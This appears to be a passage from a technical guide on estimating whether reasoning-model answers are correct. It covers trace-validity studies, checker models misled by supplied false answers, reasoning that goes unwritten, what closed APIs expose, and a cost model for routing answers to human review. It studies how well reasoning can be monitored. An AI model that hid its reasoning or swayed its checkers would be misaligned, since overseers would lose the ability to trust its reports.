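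To count the four combinations, researchers need a reliable way to check every step. Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems that records which quantities each calculation should use. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands. The task is to find the number of organs per marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. Each manatee has 18 + 21 = 39 organs, which becomes 16, and each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

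A program reads each trace and makes four checks:

1. The trace defines every quantity before using it.
2. Each definition uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes.
3. The arithmetic is right.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

If a trace added the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea, the total would be the same, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands. The trace would still fail the second check.

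Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model (124 million parameters) from scratch, using only valid traces for problems that take up to 15 operations. They then tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, including 20 and 23 operations, which are longer than any in the training data. The last column of the table below shows a share of the right answers, not of all answers.

| Operations | Valid, right | Invalid, right | Invalid, wrong | Valid, wrong | Right answers with invalid traces |
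|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 29 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 554 | 132 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 1,611 | 109 | 31.6% |

The 31.6% varied little with training. It was 32% in a second run and 29% after twice as many training steps.

Even at 23 operations, validity is a good predictor of correctness. About 94% of the valid traces had correct answers, compared with 32% of the invalid ones, for an AUROC of 0.81. But rejecting every answer with an invalid trace would discard nearly a third of the correct answers.

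The exact percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary problems. The program couldn't parse 352 of the 750 invalid traces with right answers, for example because of an undefined symbol. Another 377 used a wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the mistake didn't change the value, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common when there are only 23 possible values and many quantities are zero.

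The "valid, wrong" column mostly reflects a gap in the checker, which tests the inputs to a calculation but not how the trace combines them. In all 20 cases at 15 operations, and in 124 of the 132 cases at 20 operations, the trace multiplied the right quantities in the wrong pairs. A stricter definition of validity would exclude these traces.

### Training on scrambled and borrowed traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged traces. For the shuffled versions, they combined the tokens from the first 10% or 30% of a trace's sentences into a single block in random order. For the swapped version, they paired each problem with a trace from an unrelated problem. The models learned to write similarly damaged traces, none of which passed the checks. The table shows how often the models' answers were right.

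| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| No trace, only the answer | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering 0 would score about 15%, so the last two models had learned almost nothing that worked on long problems.

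The model trained with 10% shuffling was as accurate as the one trained on valid traces, and at 15 operations the model trained with 30% shuffling was still far more accurate than the one with no trace. The readable part of one trace used two correct values, 13 and 22, from the scrambled block before it, so the block was useful even though a step checker would have to reject it.

On a mix of problems with up to 15 operations, the model with swapped traces got 82% right and the model that wrote no trace got 88%, so the swapped traces didn't help. Most of the problems were short, and the network could solve those without writing anything. Puduppully and colleagues present the 82% as evidence that a trace can be "pure ritual", but irrelevant traces accompanied right answers only where the model didn't need a trace.

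### Right answers with flawed reasoning on other tasks

The share of right answers with flawed reasoning depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. It was about 16% in the physics traces that Yeadon and colleagues labelled. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50% to 69% for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, counting a trace as flawed if it falls below a cut-off on the paper's own quality score. The share was highest in a manual study of mathematical olympiad problems, cited in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), where only 12.5% of o1's right answers and none of DeepSeek-R1's came with a fully correct solution. Those are old models, and olympiad solutions have to meet the standard of a proof.

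For *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026), people labelled whether the source text supported each step of 437 reasoning traces. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which three language-model judges disagreed, so this figure doesn't estimate the rate among traces in general, but these are the traces on which an automatic checker would most need help.

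Valid traces with wrong answers seem much rarer. All 83 wrong answers in the physics data came with reasoning errors. A sound trace can also appear to end in a wrong answer because the answer key is incorrect. Yeadon and colleagues found incorrect or unphysical reference answers for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, and corrected the ones they kept.

### When the checker knows the answer

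A language model asked to judge reasoning may judge the conclusion instead. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in the physics traces, with and without the correct answer. Giving the models the answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed traces they flagged and the share of sound traces they passed) from 0.637 to 0.796. But they got better at finding errors only in traces with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among flawed traces with right answers, the share flagged fell by 8 points, which could be due to chance.

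They then gave seven of the models false answers labelled as correct, whereas the FORCE test changes the answer in the trace. When the false answer matched a flawed trace's conclusion, the models flagged the trace 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer. When it contradicted a sound trace's conclusion, they flagged the trace 58 points more often, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they placed the supposed error at a step in the middle of the reasoning. A checker may therefore report an error at a specific step only because the trace's final answer differs from the one it was given.

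### Finding the point where the answer settles

Even when a trace is valid, the model may not have used it to reach the answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut each trace after every sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the start of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. Unlike the stability curves discussed earlier, this method gives the model no chance to reason further.

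Suppose that the answers for an eight-sentence trace are as follows, starting with the answer before any reasoning:

26, 26, 26, 26, 26, 18, 18, 18, 18

The answer last changes at the fifth sentence, so sentences six to eight count as coming after the answer settled. Answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so Datta and colleagues also computed a smoothed version, which accepts a new answer only if it lasts for several sentences.

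The experiments used four Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the smoothed results. The last two columns are for Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Answer never changed, all models | Answer never changed, Qwen3-4B | Tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59–73% | 67.0% | 867 (43% of the trace) |
| Mathematics with short numeric answers | 13–38% | 23.5% | 1,193 (52%) |
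| Writing a search query | 63–100% | 63.0% | 107 (45%) |
| Choosing a software tool | 96–100% | 98.8% | 856 (57%) |

Overall, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of queries and then wrote another 760 tokens on average. The rate differed greatly between tasks. The model hardly ever changed its choice of tool but changed its answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. The token counts appear to leave out traces whose answer never changed, because otherwise nearly all the text in the tool task would count as coming after the decision. If so, the 856 tokens in the last row come from only about a dozen traces.

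"Decide early" is also too strong a description of what the method measures, which in multiple choice is only the most probable option at each point in the trace. If option B was the most probable throughout but its probability rose from 40% to 99%, the method would report no change, even though the reasoning had turned a guess into a near-certainty.

Removing all the reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points on multiple choice and 60 points on mathematics, which shows that much of the reasoning matters. A small classifier on the model's activations could cut about 500 tokens per question while lowering accuracy by 2 points or less on either task. The paper also reports that cutting 1,000 tokens on mathematics lowers accuracy by roughly 4 points, but its detailed results for the same classifier show a 19-point drop.

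An early answer can be wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the unsmoothed answer stayed the same from start to finish on 39.2% of questions, but accuracy was 5.2%. The model therefore started with a wrong answer and kept it on at least 34% of questions.

### What the later text can still show

Text that a model writes after settling on an answer can still be evidence of whether the answer is right. Suppose a model settles on $26 before it writes anything. No valid derivation leads from the egg problem to $26, so the trace must contain a false step, leave something out or fail to reach $26. A logical checker could catch any of these, even if the whole trace is after-the-fact justification. The model may also have difficulty writing the trace, which could show up as hedges, repeated checks or extra length. Stopping the model as soon as its answer settles saves tokens but removes this evidence.

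Regenerating the late text of a trace gives weaker evidence about its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, 67% of the average trace came after the last smoothed change of answer. Prefix consistency keeps the first 75% of a trace and regenerates the rest, so it would often cut the trace after the answer had settled. If the same answer reappears, that may only show that the model had already settled on it.

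### Reasoning that isn't written down

The small iGSM model that wrote no trace still solved at least 98% of problems with up to five operations, so it must have done those calculations inside the network. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models also increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text before any further training, the better it reasons without writing.

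As models do more of their work internally, a step missing from the written trace becomes weaker evidence that the model skipped it. If a strong model lists the facts and then writes "so the farmer makes $18", a step checker may reject the jump, but the model could easily have done the two subtractions and the multiplication without writing them down.

### Which uses need a valid trace

A score only needs to predict correctness to be useful for choosing among sampled answers, weighting votes or deciding which answers to send to a person. It doesn't need to measure reasoning, so a token count is acceptable if it predicts correctness.

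Other uses need both a right answer and a valid trace, because people rely on the steps. A student learns the method from a worked solution, a mathematician needs the proof as well as the result, and an accountant may reuse a tax calculation with next year's figures.

For these uses, a high score for the answer can't replace a check of the steps. When the check fails, it makes sense to ask for a new derivation before discarding the answer. If the model can produce one that passes a reliable check, the user has both the answer and valid reasoning for it.

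## Which methods work through an API

Most people use the strongest models through an API, a service that receives a question over the internet and returns whatever model output the provider chooses to share. The leading closed models return an answer and at most a summary of the trace, which rules out any method that needs the trace itself or its token probabilities. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and see everything, but a customer who rents one from a hosting company gets only what the host returns.

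### What Anthropic returns

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how its Claude models reason, no setting returns the raw trace. Customers can request a summary written by a different model or receive no reasoning, which is the default on recent models. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full trace. Customers can send this copy back so that the model keeps its reasoning for later turns, but they can't read or edit it.

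Asking the model to put its reasoning in the answer may not work either. On Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, the API may refuse a request to reproduce the model's internal reasoning, with "reasoning_extraction" as the refusal category.

Anthropic has also withdrawn two controls that several checking methods use. Claude models from version 4.6 onwards reject prefill, and the newest ones reject any temperature other than the default. Under the API version dated 21 October 2026, any request that sets the temperature fails on every Claude model. Neither *Thinking* nor Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a setting for log-probabilities.

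### What OpenAI and Google return

OpenAI doesn't return the reasoning text of its hosted models, but it reports exactly how many reasoning tokens each response used. Its Responses API also offers summaries of the reasoning, as OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) describes. These summaries are sometimes missing even when requested. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer received them for only about half of GPT-5's responses.

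Whether OpenAI's API offers log-probabilities depends on whether the model is reasoning. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature and log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is "none", which turns reasoning off. Developers can't turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms that the model supports neither setting. GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects "none", so it very probably has the same restriction, and a test call costing a few cents would show whether it does.

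Some smaller OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Luna, can run with reasoning off, but the API may still return incomplete probabilities. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four GPT-5 models with reasoning off. All four returned the probability of the token the model wrote, but three failed when asked for two or more of the most probable tokens at each position. One of those three later returned the top 20. The probability of the written token is enough to compute an average log-probability. Entropy and DeepConf's token confidence also need the probabilities of other likely tokens, and DeepConf uses the top 20.

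For Google's models, the best available evidence is also a forum thread. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. Someone who appears to work for Google replied that this is intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. The reply doesn't mention Gemini 4, so it's worth sending a test request before building anything that needs log-probabilities from that model.

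### Testing a host

An open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can run on any company's servers, and hosts differ in what they pass on. OpenAI's own open-weight model, gpt-oss, writes its raw trace where whoever runs it can read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how hosts should pass the trace on, and adds that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer this. OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* describes how that service returns reasoning in a separate field of each message. But a host that returns the trace may not return log-probabilities or accept prefill, so it makes sense to try three things first:

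1. Send a hard problem and compare the length of the visible reasoning with the number of reasoning tokens on the bill. A host that charges for 6,000 and returns 400 is probably returning a summary.
2. Request log-probabilities and check that they cover the reasoning as well as the answer.
3. Supply the opening of a trace with an odd detail in it, such as a farmer named Zebedee, and see whether the model carries on from there.

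The third test matters because a host may accept a supplied trace and then discard it. With gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI tells hosts to drop earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer. A researcher who didn't know this might think they were regenerating the end of a trace when the model was reasoning from scratch.

### Methods and what they need

In the table, "weaker" means a customer can run a substitute for the method, usually on a summary or the solution in the answer. The last column assumes the host returns the raw trace.

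| Method | Needs | Closed reasoning API | Hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, semantic entropy | Repeated sampling; a helper model to group free-text answers | Usable | Usable |
| Choosing the shortest trace | Repeated sampling; trace length | Usable | Usable |
| VERDI | A helper model as judge | Usable | Usable |
| VeriCoT, VeryTrace | Raw trace; a helper model | Weaker | Usable |
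| Hedge counts | Raw trace | Weaker | Usable |
| TRACT | Raw trace; repeated sampling | Weaker | Usable |
| RACE | Raw trace; repeated sampling; helper models | Weaker | Usable |
| Distance to candidate answers | Raw trace; repeated sampling; an embedding model | Weaker | Usable |
| Failed-step fraction, CoT2Graph | Raw trace; a helper model | Weaker | Usable |
| P(True) | Log-probabilities | Weaker | Usable with log-probabilities |
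| DeepConf | Log-probabilities of the top tokens; repeated sampling | Unavailable | Usable with log-probabilities |
| Self-certainty | Log-probabilities of the whole vocabulary | Unavailable | Weaker |
| Prefix consistency | Raw trace; prefill; repeated sampling | Unavailable | Usable with prefill |
| SABER | Raw trace; prefill; log-probabilities | Unavailable | Usable with both |
| CRV, ReProbe | Activations | Unavailable | Unavailable |

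Self-certainty works less well on a hosted model because its formula uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and hosts normally return probabilities for only a short list of top tokens. CRV and ReProbe use the model's activations, which text APIs don't return, so researchers need to run a copy of the model on their own hardware.

Two methods can replace P(True) on a closed API. One is to prompt the model for its confidence as a number. The other is to use a second model that does return log-probabilities to judge whether the answer is true, but the score then reflects the second model's knowledge rather than the original model's.

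### What a summary leaves out

In the eight-step egg trace, the model assumed the baking used no more eggs, reached $26, wrote "Wait, that ignores the baking" and went back. A good, accurate summary would be "The farmer has 9 eggs left after breakfast and baking, which sell for $18." In that summary, the failed-step fraction falls from 0.25 to 0 and the "wait" disappears. Hedge counts and failed-step fractions depend on false starts, which a summary meant to keep the main ideas can leave out.

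The wording also comes from the summarizing model. If that model often writes "perhaps", every answer will look a little doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both return summaries, but in the SELFDOUBT experiments, traces without hedges were far rarer for Gemini. The difference could come from the reasoning models or the summarizers, and customers can't tell which, so a hedge threshold from one provider shouldn't be used with another.

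A missing summary distorts SELFDOUBT's scores more than a poor one, because the method treats an answer as very likely to be right when its trace contains no hedges, and an empty trace contains none. On recent Claude models the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, so a program that doesn't check for this would give every answer the best possible score. The program should treat an empty field as missing data.

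Summaries can also distort measures of how the wording changes over a trace. Anthropic notes that on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the reasoning are more detailed than the rest. TRACT measures growth in hedging and step length along the trace, so on these models, some of the change it measures would come from the switch to terser text.

Published results may not apply to reasoning summaries, even from the same model. Boubnovski Martell and colleagues tested their embedding method on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a temperature of 0.7. Anthropic doesn't allow a custom temperature on that model while thinking is on, so their Claude traces were almost certainly ordinary visible text, written with thinking off. The second-to-last 30-word window of such a text can be a step in the argument, but a short summary may have only a few windows, and the second-to-last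 could easily contain the answer.

### Checking the written solution

The customer can always ask for a worked solution as part of the answer, for example with "Set out the calculation so that a colleague can check it." Asking the model to "print everything you thought" requests the trace instead and may lead to a refusal. A refusal isn't evidence that the answer is wrong, so a program should record it separately.

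VeriCoT and VeryTrace can check a worked solution in much the same way as a trace. The result is often easier to handle because the solution has fewer detours and abandoned assumptions. If the solution leaves out the baking, that error can be found in its text. The solution is also the text that matters to anyone who needs a derivation to reuse.

It makes sense to check the logic of a written solution. Counting its dead ends or hedges is usually not useful, because even a valid solution doesn't show how the model found the answer, and wrong answers often contain no hedges.

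### Reading length from the bill

Providers charge for hidden reasoning, so the bill reveals roughly how long it was. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens directly. For Claude, a customer can estimate it:

hidden reasoning ≈ output tokens billed − tokens in the visible answer

If the bill shows 2,350 output tokens and the answer has 350, the reasoning trace had about 2,000. The summary's length doesn't affect this estimate, because Anthropic charges for the original reasoning, not the summary.

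Length is one of the few properties of the trace that customers can still measure through a closed API. Token confidence added little or nothing to length in Mallappa's audit, so losing the log-probabilities may matter less than it seems. But that audit, like most of the evidence on length, used open-weight models. A customer would need labelled examples to find out whether answers with shorter reasoning are also more often right on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

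Trace lengths are comparable only between requests with the same settings, because raising the effort level makes the model reason more whether or not the problem is hard. The token count for OpenAI's pro mode covers all the work behind an answer, so it may not be the length of a single trace.

Token limits can also bias the comparison. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output at first, because a response that reaches its limit may end before the model has written any answer. The longest traces are the most likely to be cut off and are also more likely to be wrong. If one of five responses is cut off and the other four agree, the agreement is four out of five, but dropping the unfinished response would make it look like four out of four.

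### Why prefix consistency isn't available

Prefix consistency uses no log-probabilities, but it needs to cut the reasoning trace at 75% and have the model continue from there. Customers of a closed API have no readable trace to cut. They can't cut the encrypted copy either, because Anthropic requires them to return each block of reasoning complete and unmodified.

One workaround is to paste the first three quarters of the written solution into a new question and ask the model to finish it. But the model will first reason privately, and it may solve the whole problem again before continuing the text. If it gives the same answer, it is hard to tell whether the opening was sound or the model ignored it.

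Claude models before version 4.6 accept prefill when thinking is off. With Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, a developer can prompt for visible reasoning, truncate it, and have the model regenerate the ending. This is a proper regeneration test, but it tests an older model working without its hidden reasoning.

### Accept, reject or ask a person

The remaining methods are cheap but imperfect, while having a competent person check answers is slow and expensive. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies how to combine a cheap check with an expensive, reliable one. The best policy uses two thresholds. It accepts answers that score above the higher one, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to the reliable check.

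A simple cost model shows why. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, given its score. Accepting a wrong answer costs *a*, rejecting a right one costs *r*, and asking a person, who is assumed never to be mistaken, costs *s*. The expected costs are

accept: (1 − p) × a

reject: p × r

ask a person: s

Accepting an answer has no higher expected loss than asking a person when p ≥ 1 − s/a, and rejecting it has no higher expected loss than asking when p ≤ s/r.

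Suppose a company uses a model to work out price quotes. A wrong quote costs it $50 on average. Throwing away a right one and starting again costs $20 on average, because the delay loses some orders. A person can check a quote for $4. The thresholds are then 1 − 4/50 = 0.92 and 4/20 = 0.20. A quote with a 95% chance of being right goes straight to the customer, one with a 60% chance goes to a person, and one with a 10% chance goes back for another attempt.

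The middle range shrinks as the person's time becomes more expensive. At about $14.29, the two thresholds meet at 0.71. Above that price it is never worth asking a person, so the company should accept anything above 0.71 and reject the rest.

These thresholds apply to the probability that an answer is right, not to the raw score. If accuracy doesn't rise steadily with the score, two cut-offs on the raw score may put answers in the wrong group.

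### The procedure, with prices

Suppose the quotes come from Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. For each 300-token question, the model uses about 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and writes a 400-token solution. A second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, checks the solution at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*). A checker from another company is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first model, though it still might.

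1. **Sample.** Send the question five times in separate conversations, asking for a numbered solution and a final answer in a fixed format. The default temperature is the only choice, but the answers can still differ.
2. **Measure agreement.** Put the answers into the same form, so that "$18" and "18 dollars" match, and count the most common one. Refusals and unfinished responses count towards the five.
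3. **Check the solution.** Take the solution with the shortest hidden reasoning among those that reached the winning answer. A program recalculates the arithmetic. The second model lists the facts in the question *before* it sees the solution, then checks that the solution uses them and that each step follows. It doesn't learn how the vote went, because knowing the favoured answer could sway it.
4. **Decide.** Look up how often answers with this result were right in the past, and compare that share with the two thresholds.

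| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 300 × $4/million + 2,400 × $20/million | $0.049 |
| Five samples | 5 × $0.0492 | $0.246 |
| Check | 1,000 × $2/million + 1,000 × $10/million | $0.012 |
| **Total** | | **$0.258** |

The five samples would cost $0.492 with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both charge $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Most of the cost is for hidden reasoning, so hard questions can cost much more. A single response with 25,000 output tokens would cost $0.50 on Opus 5.5.

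To make the decision, the company needs to know how often the answer is right for each combination of results. Suppose it runs the procedure on 500 past quotes whose correct values it knows. The figures here are invented.

| Agreement | Solution check | Quotes | Right | Share right | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Pass | 300 | 291 | 97% | Accept |
| 5 of 5 | Fail | 40 | 30 | 75% | Person |
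| 4 of 5 | Pass | 60 | 51 | 85% | Person |
| 4 of 5 | Fail | 20 | 11 | 55% | Person |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | Pass | 45 | 23 | 51% | Person |
| 3 of 5 or fewer | Fail | 35 | 6 | 17% | Retry |

If four of the five answers to the egg problem were $18 and the solution passed, the answer would go to a person, since 85% is below 92%. If all five were $26, the answer would also go to a person if the checker flagged the missing baking. If the checker did not flag it, the company would accept a wrong answer. The nine wrong answers in the top row are cases like this.

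For these 500 quotes, the nine accepted errors cost $450, the 165 checks by a person cost $660, and the six right answers sent back cost $120. That is $2.46 per quote, or $2.72 with the API calls. Having a person check a single answer to every question would cost $4.05 per quote. Accepting the winning answer every time would let through 88 errors and cost $8.80 per quote before API charges. None of these totals includes the cost of replacing the wrong answers that the procedure or the person catches.

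The retry could use a stronger model, at about $0.50 with Fable 5.2, or a clearer version of the question, since low agreement sometimes means that the question is ambiguous. Running the same five samples again would be a poor retry, because a model that tends to give a wrong answer will probably give it again. If the second round's answer isn't accepted either, it should go to a person.

### Setting the thresholds

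The costs set the two thresholds, and the labelled examples determine which answers fall on each side. A small group of examples gives only a rough estimate. With 291 right out of 300, the 95% interval for the top row is about 94% to 98%, which is above the 92% threshold. With 6 right out of 35, the interval for the bottom row is 8% to 33%, so the true share of correct answers could well be above the 20% threshold. That mistake would be fairly cheap, because if the share were really 30%, a retry would cost $6 on average, compared with $4 for a person.

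Some organizations can't estimate the loss from an error, so they set a limit instead, such as at most 1% wrong among accepted answers. Supporting a 1% limit takes around 300 accepted answers with no errors, because if none of *n* accepted answers is wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Anyone who tries many cut-offs on the same examples and keeps the best should confirm it on examples they haven't used.

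The examples also need to resemble the questions the system will receive, because the same thresholds will let through more errors if the questions get harder.

Collecting the examples is the largest one-off expense, at $2,000 for 500 labels at $4 each. Running the procedure on them adds $129. Each later quote costs $1.33 less to check than it would if a person checked every quote, so the company recovers both expenses after about 1,600 quotes.

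### After a model update

A new model can change how often the five answers agree, how long the reasoning is and how the solutions read. If it does, the shares in the table no longer apply, even if the new model is better overall. A stronger model may make fewer errors but repeat them more consistently, which would make five matching answers weaker evidence than before.

A model can change without getting a new name in the API. OpenAI's name "chat-latest" always points to the current ChatGPT model, and the company replaced the model behind it in August and again in October 2026. In September, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images, and recommended that affected customers rerun their evaluations. Choosing a fixed model version avoids replacements like those behind "chat-latest", but not changes like the September fix.

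According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 uses medium effort by default and Fable 5.2 uses high. Changing only the model name therefore also changes the amount of reasoning, which affects every comparison based on length. Setting the effort level in each request prevents this.

After any such change, the company can run the 500 labelled quotes again for about $129 if token prices and lengths stay the same. It doesn't need to pay for new labelling because the correct values haven't changed. Sending more answers to a person would be safer until the results are in.

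Unannounced changes are harder to catch because accepted answers normally get no further check. The company can have a person check a random 5% of them. With 1,000 quotes a week and 600 accepted, that is 30 checks a week, or $120. Over four weeks, a true error rate of 3% would produce about four errors in 120 checks, while a rate of 10% would produce about twelve. That difference should be visible, but a rise from 3% to 4% wouldn't be.
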